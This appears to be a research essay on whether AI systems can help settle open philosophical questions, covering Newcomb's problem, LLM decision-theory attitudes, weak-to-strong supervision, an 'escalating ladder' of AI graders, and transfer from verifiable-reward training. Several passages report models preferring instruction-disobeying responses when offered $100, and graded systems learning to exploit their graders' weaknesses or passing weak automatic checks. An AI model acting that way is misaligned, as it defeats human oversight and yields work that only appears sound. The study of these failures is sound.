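People sometimes find a way to avoid two of the unpleasant results at once. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) presents rankings that do so while keeping standard axioms such as the Pareto principle, on which a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement. But the paper qualifies this success with the word "superficially", and suggests that a modified version of the Repugnant Conclusion, due to Spears and Budolfson, may not be counterintuitive at all. Proof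 can establish that the rankings satisfy the axioms, but not whether the modified conclusion is acceptable, which is a matter of judgement.

The people who know these theorems best still disagree about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. In the joint statement *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agreed that a theory of population ethics does not have to avoid the conclusion to be acceptable. They included Spears and Budolfson, who have an impossibility result of their own. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, a summary of the statement, some of the 29 think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would not matter much, and others think it makes no sense.

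Mistakes in logic probably don't explain much of this disagreement, since the signatories can all follow the proofs. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than 29 signatures might suggest, because anyone who thinks a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would not have signed. Still, they agreed on how much weight to give a premise without agreeing on the premise itself, and that agreement did not follow from any theorem.

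### Newcomb's problem

The second case is Newcomb's problem, in which the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the person to leave the visible $1,000. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Robert Nozick, who published the problem in 1969, argued that two ways of reasoning about it both seem valid. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

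| Choice | Payoff if the closed box is full | Payoff if it is empty | Average payoff given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates a choice by the payoff someone should expect on learning that they had made it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends one box, which has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than taking both.

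Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the effects of a choice. The closed box is already full or empty when the person chooses, so the choice can't change its contents. If it is full with probability q, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so CDT recommends it.

A perfect prover could go further. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one box has the higher average payoff when

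p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which is true whenever p is above 0.5005. A follower of EDT should therefore take one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, but no accuracy would persuade a follower of CDT. Both sides accept this calculation, and both accept the $990,000 and the $11,000. One-boxers regard the difference as the point of the problem. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards people for being the kind of person who makes a bad choice, and that someone standing in front of a full box would still be $1,000 richer for taking both.

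Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the mere addition paradox. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and the dominance principle, which forbids choosing an option that does worse in every possible case. A prover can show that no choice satisfies both principles when the expectation depends on the choice in the way evidential decision theory (EDT) requires, but not which principle to give up. The paper also argues that EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) both misdescribe the causal structure of the situation. Functional decision theory (FDT) also redescribes it, by treating the person's choice and the predictor's forecast as two results of the same reasoning, and recommends taking one box. Because these are disagreements about how to state the problem, people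 would have to resolve them before using a prover, or else the prover would have to work through each version separately.

Even a theory's own recommendation can be unclear. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Critics argue that EDT tells people who enjoy smoking to stop, because smoking is evidence that they have the condition, and that this advice is absurd. Defenders of EDT answer that a person who notices the desire already has the evidence, so smoking adds nothing. People have to fill in the details of the case before anyone can calculate what EDT recommends, even though this looks like a closed conditional question.

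### Ability and attitude in language models

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset that tests AI systems separately on derivation and premise choice. Its questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. There are 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

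Oesterheld and his co-authors found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to one-box. According to the summary in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When Anthropic later evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, it likewise found that greater capability "was correlated with attitudes" more favorable to EDT (quoted in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026).

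The shift is not simply a conversion to EDT. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Mythos had nearly reached the top capability score but was not close to endorsing every EDT answer. Opus 4.7 said no when asked directly whether it endorsed EDT. In comments on the post, people who made the dataset said that EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions, so the trend could equally be a shift toward FDT. But they also judged that FDT gives the EDT answer on 13 of 17 unconfounded questions where Opus 4.7 did not consistently give it, so a preference for FDT over EDT can't explain most of the exceptions.

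The makers also pointed out that some attitude questions partly measure other things. In one, an AI assistant helping Alice with a program to train an AI agent notices that the agent will end up behaving more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered all four times that the assistant doesn't have to warn her, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who prefers EDT could give the same answer if they think an assistant need not mention every such thing. Sixteen of the answers that fell short of full agreement with EDT came from confounded questions of this type.

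Models behave less uniformly in a game than the trend in attitudes suggests. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. With a very similar partner the game resembles Newcomb's problem, since a player's own choice is evidence about the partner's. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that. The models' reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, so they were not cooperating simply out of generosity. Ten decisions per level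 is a small sample, but the gap between always cooperating and never cooperating is too wide to be chance.

### Whether the shift is evidence

If models that understand decision theory better are more inclined to one-box, one might conclude that one-boxing is probably right, since understanding a subject often moves people toward the truth about it. For example, a student who follows the Monty Hall calculation stops believing that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

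But the student's new answer can be checked, and the models' agreement has a more ordinary explanation. The models learn from overlapping text, so they are not independent judges. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal post, reports that leading models of early 2026 all took one box in Newcomb's problem. It suggests that the training text may favor this answer, perhaps because it is common among people who write about decision theory online, such as members of the forum LessWrong. That would also fit the link with ability, since a stronger model may be better at absorbing both the logic of its training text and the opinions in it.

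Another reason for caution is that most decision theorists who answered the PhilPapers survey would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If expertise is a guide to the right answer, this is evidence against the models' answer. One could argue that the models are right about something the specialists missed, or that the specialists' teachers trained them into a consensus. But training could equally explain the models' answer.

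The shift could still be weak evidence that one-boxing is right. As a rough illustration, suppose someone assumes that the question has a right answer and starts with a 50% probability that it is one-boxing. They think there is a 20% chance that growing ability moves models toward the right answer. Otherwise, the training text determines the result, with a 90% chance of a shift toward one-boxing whether or not one-boxing is right. The chance of seeing the shift is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if one-boxing is right and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it is wrong. Seeing it should raise their probability from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.72), or about 56%. If they instead put the chance that ability moves models toward the right answer at 5%, their probability should rise to only about 51%.

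Better evidence would need to separate the effects of ability from the effects of shared training text. Researchers could train models of different strengths on text without discussions of decision theory and see whether the stronger ones still came to prefer one-boxing. A model might also produce a new argument that two-boxers found hard to answer. People could then judge the argument itself, and the model's score and training would matter much less.

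### The value of ruling things out

Formal skill can contribute more to an open question than the number of positions it excludes suggests. There are 16 ways to accept or reject the four claims in the mere addition paradox, and the proof excludes only one of them, accepting all four. But that is the combination people are most likely to start with.

The proof also limits how confident anyone can be in the four claims together. Since at least one of them must be false, the probabilities a person gives to each claim being false have to add up to at least 1. For someone who is 90% sure of each claim, they add up to only 0.4. Average confidence can be at most 75%, and someone who is 99% sure of transitivity can be at most 67% confident on average in the other three. The proof gives people a reason to lower their confidence without any experiment, and they would not have had that reason without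 it.

Settling conditional claims also helps people choose premises. Someone who liked the average view because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion may drop it when they learn that it prefers adding one miserable life to adding 1,000 good enough ones. A club that knows no voting rule can meet both of its conditions will not waste time looking for one. An AI system that is very good at proofs could do much of this work, including for theories that nobody has yet had the patience to examine.

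How much formal skill helps depends on the question. If people disagree because they have not noticed what their views imply, an AI that is good at proofs might end the dispute. It is less likely to help when they already know the implications, as did the 29 scholars who signed the statement on the Repugnant Conclusion. The same is true of one-boxers and two-boxers, who have been exchanging the same two calculations about Newcomb's problem since 1969.

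## Generalization from easy to hard questions and from weak to strong supervisors

People can grade an AI system's answers only when they can work out the right answers themselves, so they want to know whether a system trained on such questions also does well on harder ones. They cannot test this directly on questions that nobody can answer, so researchers simulate the situation with questions whose answers they know. They hide some of the answers during training, then use them to grade the model.

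Researchers have studied this kind of generalization in two ways. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization give a model correct answers to easy questions only and then test it on hard ones. This simulates a teacher who can mark school exercises but not research problems. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. The weaker model stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI system.

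### How the experiments work

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, set out the weak-to-strong design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It has four steps:

1. Split a set of questions with known answers in half, and train a small model on the correct answers to one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor answer the other half. Some of its answers are wrong.
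3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those answers as if they were correct.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which shows what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model then take the same test on new questions. Burns and colleagues compare their scores with a measure called performance gap recovered:

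performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50% of the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers 0%, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers recovers 100%.

This percentage measures how well the supervision brings out a student's ability, so a more accurate student can have a lower percentage. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise two stronger models on recognizing what is in a photograph. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering only 42%.

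Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used the easy-to-hard design in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested a model on hard questions after showing it easy questions with answers, hard questions with answers, or no examples. Their measure, supervision gap recovered, is (easy − none) / (hard − none). If the model scores 40% with no examples, 48% after easy ones and 50% after hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

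### Students that beat their supervisors

Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Judge whether an answer is right, on subjects such as science, common sense and ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
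| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modeling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the size of the gain varied widely. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess. Results were poorest on reward modeling, which is the task closest to how companies train chatbots, since they use models of human preferences to decide which replies to reinforce.

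Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor's labels contradicted them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or hurt performance, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

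A student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model has already learned most of the relevant skills from its original training text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. The pattern of the supervisor's mistakes also matters. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 750 right. If the 250 mistakes fall at random, most labels are right in any group of similar questions, and a student that learns the general pattern can score well above 75%. But if the mistakes are all on one topic, where the supervisor is always wrong, the student can learn them as easily as the rest. It then scores 75% too and recovers none of the gap.

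Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels. When the supervisor was a cut-down version of the student, whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it. They then made copying easy by including the supervisor's answer in every question. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence method.

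In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because language models learn from human-written text, and a very capable one may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including the mistakes.

### Training on easy questions only

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used four question sets, ranging from third-grade science to college science, and measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. For the main results, they put eight or ten worked examples in the model's prompt. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the supervision gap.

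Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since ten easy questions can't teach it college physics, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. Easy examples can even be better in practice, because people make fewer mistakes when labeling them. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard tests.

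Recovering 100% of this gap only means matching a model that saw ten hard examples, or 160 in some versions of the experiment. The benefit also shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues add that the models may have seen some test questions in their training text, in which case recall would explain part of the result.

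Burns and colleagues found a clearer failure to generalize in chess. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below cutoffs ranging from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, beyond the range they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than models that had not trained on puzzles, and sometimes slightly worse.

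Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared models trained to write solutions to competition mathematics problems with models, called evaluators, trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The problems had difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained both kinds of model only on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3.

Sun and colleagues tested the evaluators by having a model write many solutions to each problem and then vote on the answer, with more weight on solutions that the evaluator rated highly. The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and by a larger margin on the hard problems. They concluded that skill at judging solutions extends to harder problems better than skill at writing them does. They found something similar with code, where an evaluator trained only on introductory programming problems chose among 16 programs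 for each harder problem. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition-level problems rose from 0% to 3%.

The gains were much smaller when the evaluator's marks served as rewards for training a model to write better solutions. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the model solved about three more.

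### Models that learn the wrong lesson

Most of these experiments changed the difficulty of the questions and kept the subject the same. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) also changed the subject, the style and the language. They trained models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing is right 50% of the time. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, and the models did well on many of them. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained only on judging responses to programming instructions judged responses about US history correctly 84% of the time.

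Clymer and colleagues then wrote test cases to find out what the models had learned. Some instructions told the responder not to do something but offered it $100 for doing it anyway. The models often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that contained common misconceptions.

Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple rule that picks the response the original language model rates as more probable text. Across all the tests, the trained model was right 66% of the time but matched this rule's choice 70% of the time. It seems to have learned something closer to "sounds like a good reply on the internet" than to "follows the instruction". These two criteria favor the same response on most ordinary questions, so ordinary test scores didn't reveal the difference. They had only weak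 evidence about why this happens.

They collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tested several training methods on it. The best method scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the cases meant to expose shortcuts.

### What later work confirmed and limited

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted that strong students can beat weak supervisors and have asked when and why. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations, all of which involve something that keeps the student from copying its supervisor perfectly. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor can, its training may discourage it from fitting the labels too closely, or training may stop before it has absorbed the supervisor's mistakes.

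*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds and experiments. The student's performance depends on having an accurate supervisor with well-calibrated confidence, and the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. Knowing when to stop is hard without the correct answers. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap by stopping at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to find it. Using only the supervisor's labels to decide, they gained about 5 points.

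Other theoretical work is less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three strategies, including the one Burns and colleagues used, and concludes that each falls short. In its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the right answers, however much data it gets. The alternative it proposes is better in theory but impractical. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a model by Wu and Sahai in which the student either generalizes well or falls to random guessing, depending on the conditions.

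Performance also suffers when the test questions differ from the training questions. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit their supervisors' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows for correction, and confident but wrong labels do the most damage when the questions change in this way. The paper proposes teaching the student which labels to trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. The student starts with questions on which all the supervisors agree. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that was.

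Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that agreement between supervisors is a limited guide to accuracy. Suppose two supervisors estimate a quantity as 104 and 106. If the true value is 105, one estimate is 1 too low and the other is 1 too high. If it is 100, they are 4 and 6 too high. The estimates differ by 2 in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal an error the supervisors share.

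The same problem arises in judging whether a student has beaten its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' answers and the resulting students are identical, but the correct answers differ. The student does worse than its supervisor in the first case, with an average squared error of 4.25 against 3.25, and better in the second, with 8.25 against 11.25. Without any correct answers, no method is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling these cases apart, even with unlimited unmarked questions, though a limited number of correct answers can be enough. These results are for simple linear learners, but the obstacle doesn't come from the learner's simplicity, because no one can tell which of two answer keys is right from data that fit both.

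### From hard questions to open ones

In all these experiments, researchers needed the correct answers to the hard questions to grade the student, and in the weak-to-strong design they also needed them to train the ceiling model. Nobody can compute the performance gap recovered for population ethics, because all three scores in the formula would be unknown. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable answers.

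The hard questions were also mostly of the same kind as the easy ones. A level 5 mathematics problem may need more steps than a level 2 problem, but the standard for a valid step is the same. A chess puzzle has a best move whether it is rated 800 or 2,200. There is no such agreed standard for choosing premises, so a model could generalize perfectly from easy to hard closed questions without having any particular skill at choosing them.

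Clymer and colleagues' results are some evidence against drawing this line too firmly. Programming and US history have little in common, yet a model that learned to judge responses about one did well on the other. But a language model has read many correct statements about US history. If supervision works by bringing out what a model already knows, it should work when the right answer is in the training text and the model can recognize it. The training text has arguments for both sides of the Repugnant Conclusion, so supervision might bring out the better-supported answer or only the most common one.

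Burns and colleagues recognize that their results may be too optimistic because the models learned from human text. Their experiment with photographs partly addresses this, because the students had never seen labels during their original training and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. They had formed useful categories on their own, and AlexNet's flawed labels were enough to connect those categories to names. The researchers could check that the categories were the right ones because people agree about what the photographs show. A model might form moral concepts in a similar way, and people could then use clear cases to bring them out, but they would have less agreement to check those concepts against.

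Of the 22 language tasks in the experiments, the four closest to philosophy come from a collection called ETHICS and cover justice, duties, virtue and utilitarianism. In the task on duties, for example, the model reads a request and an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid. Each question in these four tasks has an expected answer. Burns and colleagues hide the names of the tasks in their charts for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how well supervision worked on these four. When they describe how their method could help make advanced AI systems safe, they assume that nobody needs to solve hard philosophical questions about human values first.

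Training on closed questions also makes it difficult to see what a model has learned. For the Monty Hall problem, the correct solution is also the one a well-read person would give. A model that learned to give true answers and a model that learned to answer as such a person would could therefore have identical scores on closed questions. The two models might answer an open question differently, and people would have no answer key with which to determine which kind of model they had.

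Human supervisors' mistakes on open questions may also be easy for a student to copy. If everyone who marks answers about population ethics underestimates the difference between a million people and a billion, the marks will contain a consistent error that the student can learn, which would do much more harm than random mistakes.

Li and Cai's result suggests that a few correct answers could reveal such a problem. But they assume that the questions with correct answers are a random sample of the questions the student has to answer, and closed questions are not a random sample of philosophical ones.

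### The escalating ladder

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organization Forethought, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to get AI systems that are much better than humans at philosophy. Human philosophers would first grade AI systems on philosophical competence, and developers would modify the systems to earn better grades. This should produce systems somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. The post calls this an "escalating ladder". The graders would judge a system's reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusions, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion could count against it.

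The author compares the ladder to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that may be better than they are at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested a simple form of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without help. The researchers chose tasks that human specialists can already do, so specialists could judge the answers, but nobody could do that at the upper levels of the ladder.

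The ladder depends on the assumption that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The post's example is that seeing that Parfit is doing very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at his level. A reader commenting at Forethought objects that this assumption is "not at all obvious".

Sun and colleagues found that evaluators generalize better than writers, which is some evidence for the assumption. But their evaluators judged steps in mathematics, where each step is either correct or not, and the researchers could use the correct final answers to check whether the evaluators' judgements had helped. A philosophical argument often depends on a step such as "a life barely worth living still makes the world better", which no rule of inference can settle. Readers today can also draw on decades of replies from other philosophers to recognize that Parfit's work is good.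 A new argument by an AI system would not have those replies.

Researchers could test the assumption on people by having undergraduates grade anonymous essays by doctoral students and professors, then comparing the undergraduates' rankings with those of experienced philosophers. If the undergraduates ranked the professors' essays about as the experts did, that would support the first step of the ladder. It would not show that the same holds for graders and essays far above the human level.

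The author accepts that the ability to recognize good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to do it, but would be surprised if this happened abruptly. The easy-to-hard experiments suggest that a gradual decline is more likely, since third-grade examples still helped with college science, though less than eighth-grade examples did. A gradual decline could be harder to notice, because each generation of graders would be only slightly worse than the one before.

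Burns and colleagues tried putting two models of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. Each model learned from the next smaller model and then labeled new questions for the next larger one. This helped considerably on chess. In early experiments, it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling, which means predicting human judgements of quality and is the most similar of the three tasks to grading philosophy.

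In a ladder, each model supervises the next stronger one. This can work better than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly, if each step recovers enough of the gap between the supervisor's score and the stronger model's ceiling. Suppose the weakest supervisor scores 60% and the three models above it have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. If each step recovers half of the gap, the three models score 65%, 72.5% and about 81%. Direct supervision that recovered half of the gap would reach only 75%. But if each step of the ladder recovers a quarter of the gap, the strongest model scores about 73%, which is worse than direct supervision. On chess, small steps recovered much more of the gap than a large one, so the ladder helped.

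Mistakes also pass from each step to the next. A system trained to earn high grades will tend to find whatever its grader overrates. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model used for grading in this way has to judge well in the worst case, not only on average, because the system it grades can learn to exploit its weaknesses. If human philosophers are too impressed by technical vocabulary, the first generation of AI systems will learn to use more of it, and may then reward it in the next generation.

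Good grades might also leave the central disagreements unresolved. The author concedes that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, so AI systems could become more competent while moving toward different conclusions. The author doubts that this would happen, arguing that people already know some things in philosophy that consistency alone can't establish. One is that logical positivism is false (roughly, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or if experience could confirm it). The author also compares philosophy to biology, where enough competence lets people see that the theory of evolution is true. Enough competence in philosophy might do the same for some moral theories. Biologists, however, had fossils and breeding experiments to show them which theory was right.

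The author's main check on the ladder is convergence. Developers could train several different AI systems and trust the conclusions they all reach. But systems that learned from similar text, and whose chain of supervision began with the same human graders, could share a mistake, and Li and Cai's result shows that comparing their answers would not expose it.

Commenters also discuss a related proposal by Carl Shulman to select reasoning methods by their results on checkable questions. One suggests adding philosophical cases where people are confident which view is right. Another replies that this leaves open how to decide which answers to label as right. The post illustrates the difficulty when its author claims to know that one-third is the correct answer to Sleeping Beauty, a problem that still divides philosophers. The author invites readers who disagree to substitute another example.

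## Transfer from mathematics and code to other reasoning

Developers already train language models on huge numbers of questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. If this training improved reasoning in general, a strong record in mathematics would be some evidence of good reasoning about population ethics. Researchers can test part of this idea by training a model on one subject and measuring how much it improves on others, a gain they call transfer.

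### Training with an automatic check

Verifiable-reward training is a kind of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. An automatic check decides the reward. One round has four steps:

1. The developers pick a question whose answer they have on file, such as a competition mathematics problem.
2. The model writes several responses. The experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 16 for each question.
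3. A program compares the final answer in each response with the one on file and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. A training step makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right response scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every response scores the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs many questions that the model sometimes gets right.

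Mathematics and programming have many problems with checkable answers, and a program can check a response with little compute and give the same result every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects for training. The Monty Hall problem would be suitable too, but the Repugnant Conclusion would not, because there is no established answer about whether it is true. A developer could enter "true" as the answer, but the model would then learn to agree with the developer.

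An automatic check can also reward flawed work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that incorrect code can pass weak tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of training methods, points out that a check of only the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it. Such a check would have given OpenAI's o1 full reward on the altered chameleon puzzle, although o1 gave the argument for the original puzzle. This is a bigger problem for open questions, where the argument is most of what anyone can judge.

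### What training on mathematics improves

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model trained to predict text but with little training in answering questions. They gave one copy verifiable-reward training on mathematics problems only. They trained other copies to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, using only solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Its imitation column is for the copy trained on the larger model's long, step-by-step "thinking" responses.

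| Test | Before training | After imitation | After verifiable-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
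| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained with verifiable rewards improved on all 12 tests in the study, including the five that the table leaves out. The copy trained by imitation got better at mathematics, science and planning but worse at most other things.

Verifiable-reward training raised the average score across science, programming, planning and medicine from 30% to 51% (the paper prints 60%, but its four scores average 51%). This average probably overstates the general improvement, because planning alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The imitating copies also reached nearly 70% on planning, so a large part of the planning gain may come from simply learning to work through such questions. On the other three tests, the average gain was about 10 points.

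Huan and colleagues think imitation and reinforcement learning differ because imitation pulls a model toward someone else's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model could already produce. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics mainly changed how often the model used logical words such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

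The same pattern appeared among more than 20 published models, which were compared using a transferability index. The index divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. It can mislead when a model barely improves at mathematics, because the denominator is then very small. In the controlled experiment, the copy that gained least in mathematics had the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5%.

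Studies from 2026 have found uneven transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whatever the training subject. Science accuracy improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but accuracy on logic and puzzles hardly changed except after training on logic or puzzles.

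This is a bad sign for transfer to philosophy. Logic puzzles have definite answers and need several steps of deduction, so they seem closer to competition mathematics than population ethics is. If training on mathematics does little for logic puzzles, a large gain on contested questions would be surprising. Even training on other subjects improved the model's mathematics, which suggests that the training partly brought out skill the model already had from its original training text. Hase and colleagues explained their easy-to-hard results in the same way.

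Other results are modest. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and programming. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning about long stories. On a task of assigning people to teams, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the model's score from 25.7% to 23.5%. On murder mysteries, models that had first studied the mathematician George Pólya's general problem-solving strategies scored about 57%, compared with 53% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The extent of transfer is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

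### Open-ended requests

The tests so far all have answer keys. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested models on open-ended requests from users. Comparisons of this kind often confuse the effect of the training questions with that of the reward method, so they varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each, drawn from competition mathematics, a web collection covering many subjects, or ordinary chatbot conversations. The reward came from either an answer check or a reward model, which predicts human preferences and is not given the correct answer.

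| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
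| Conversations | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

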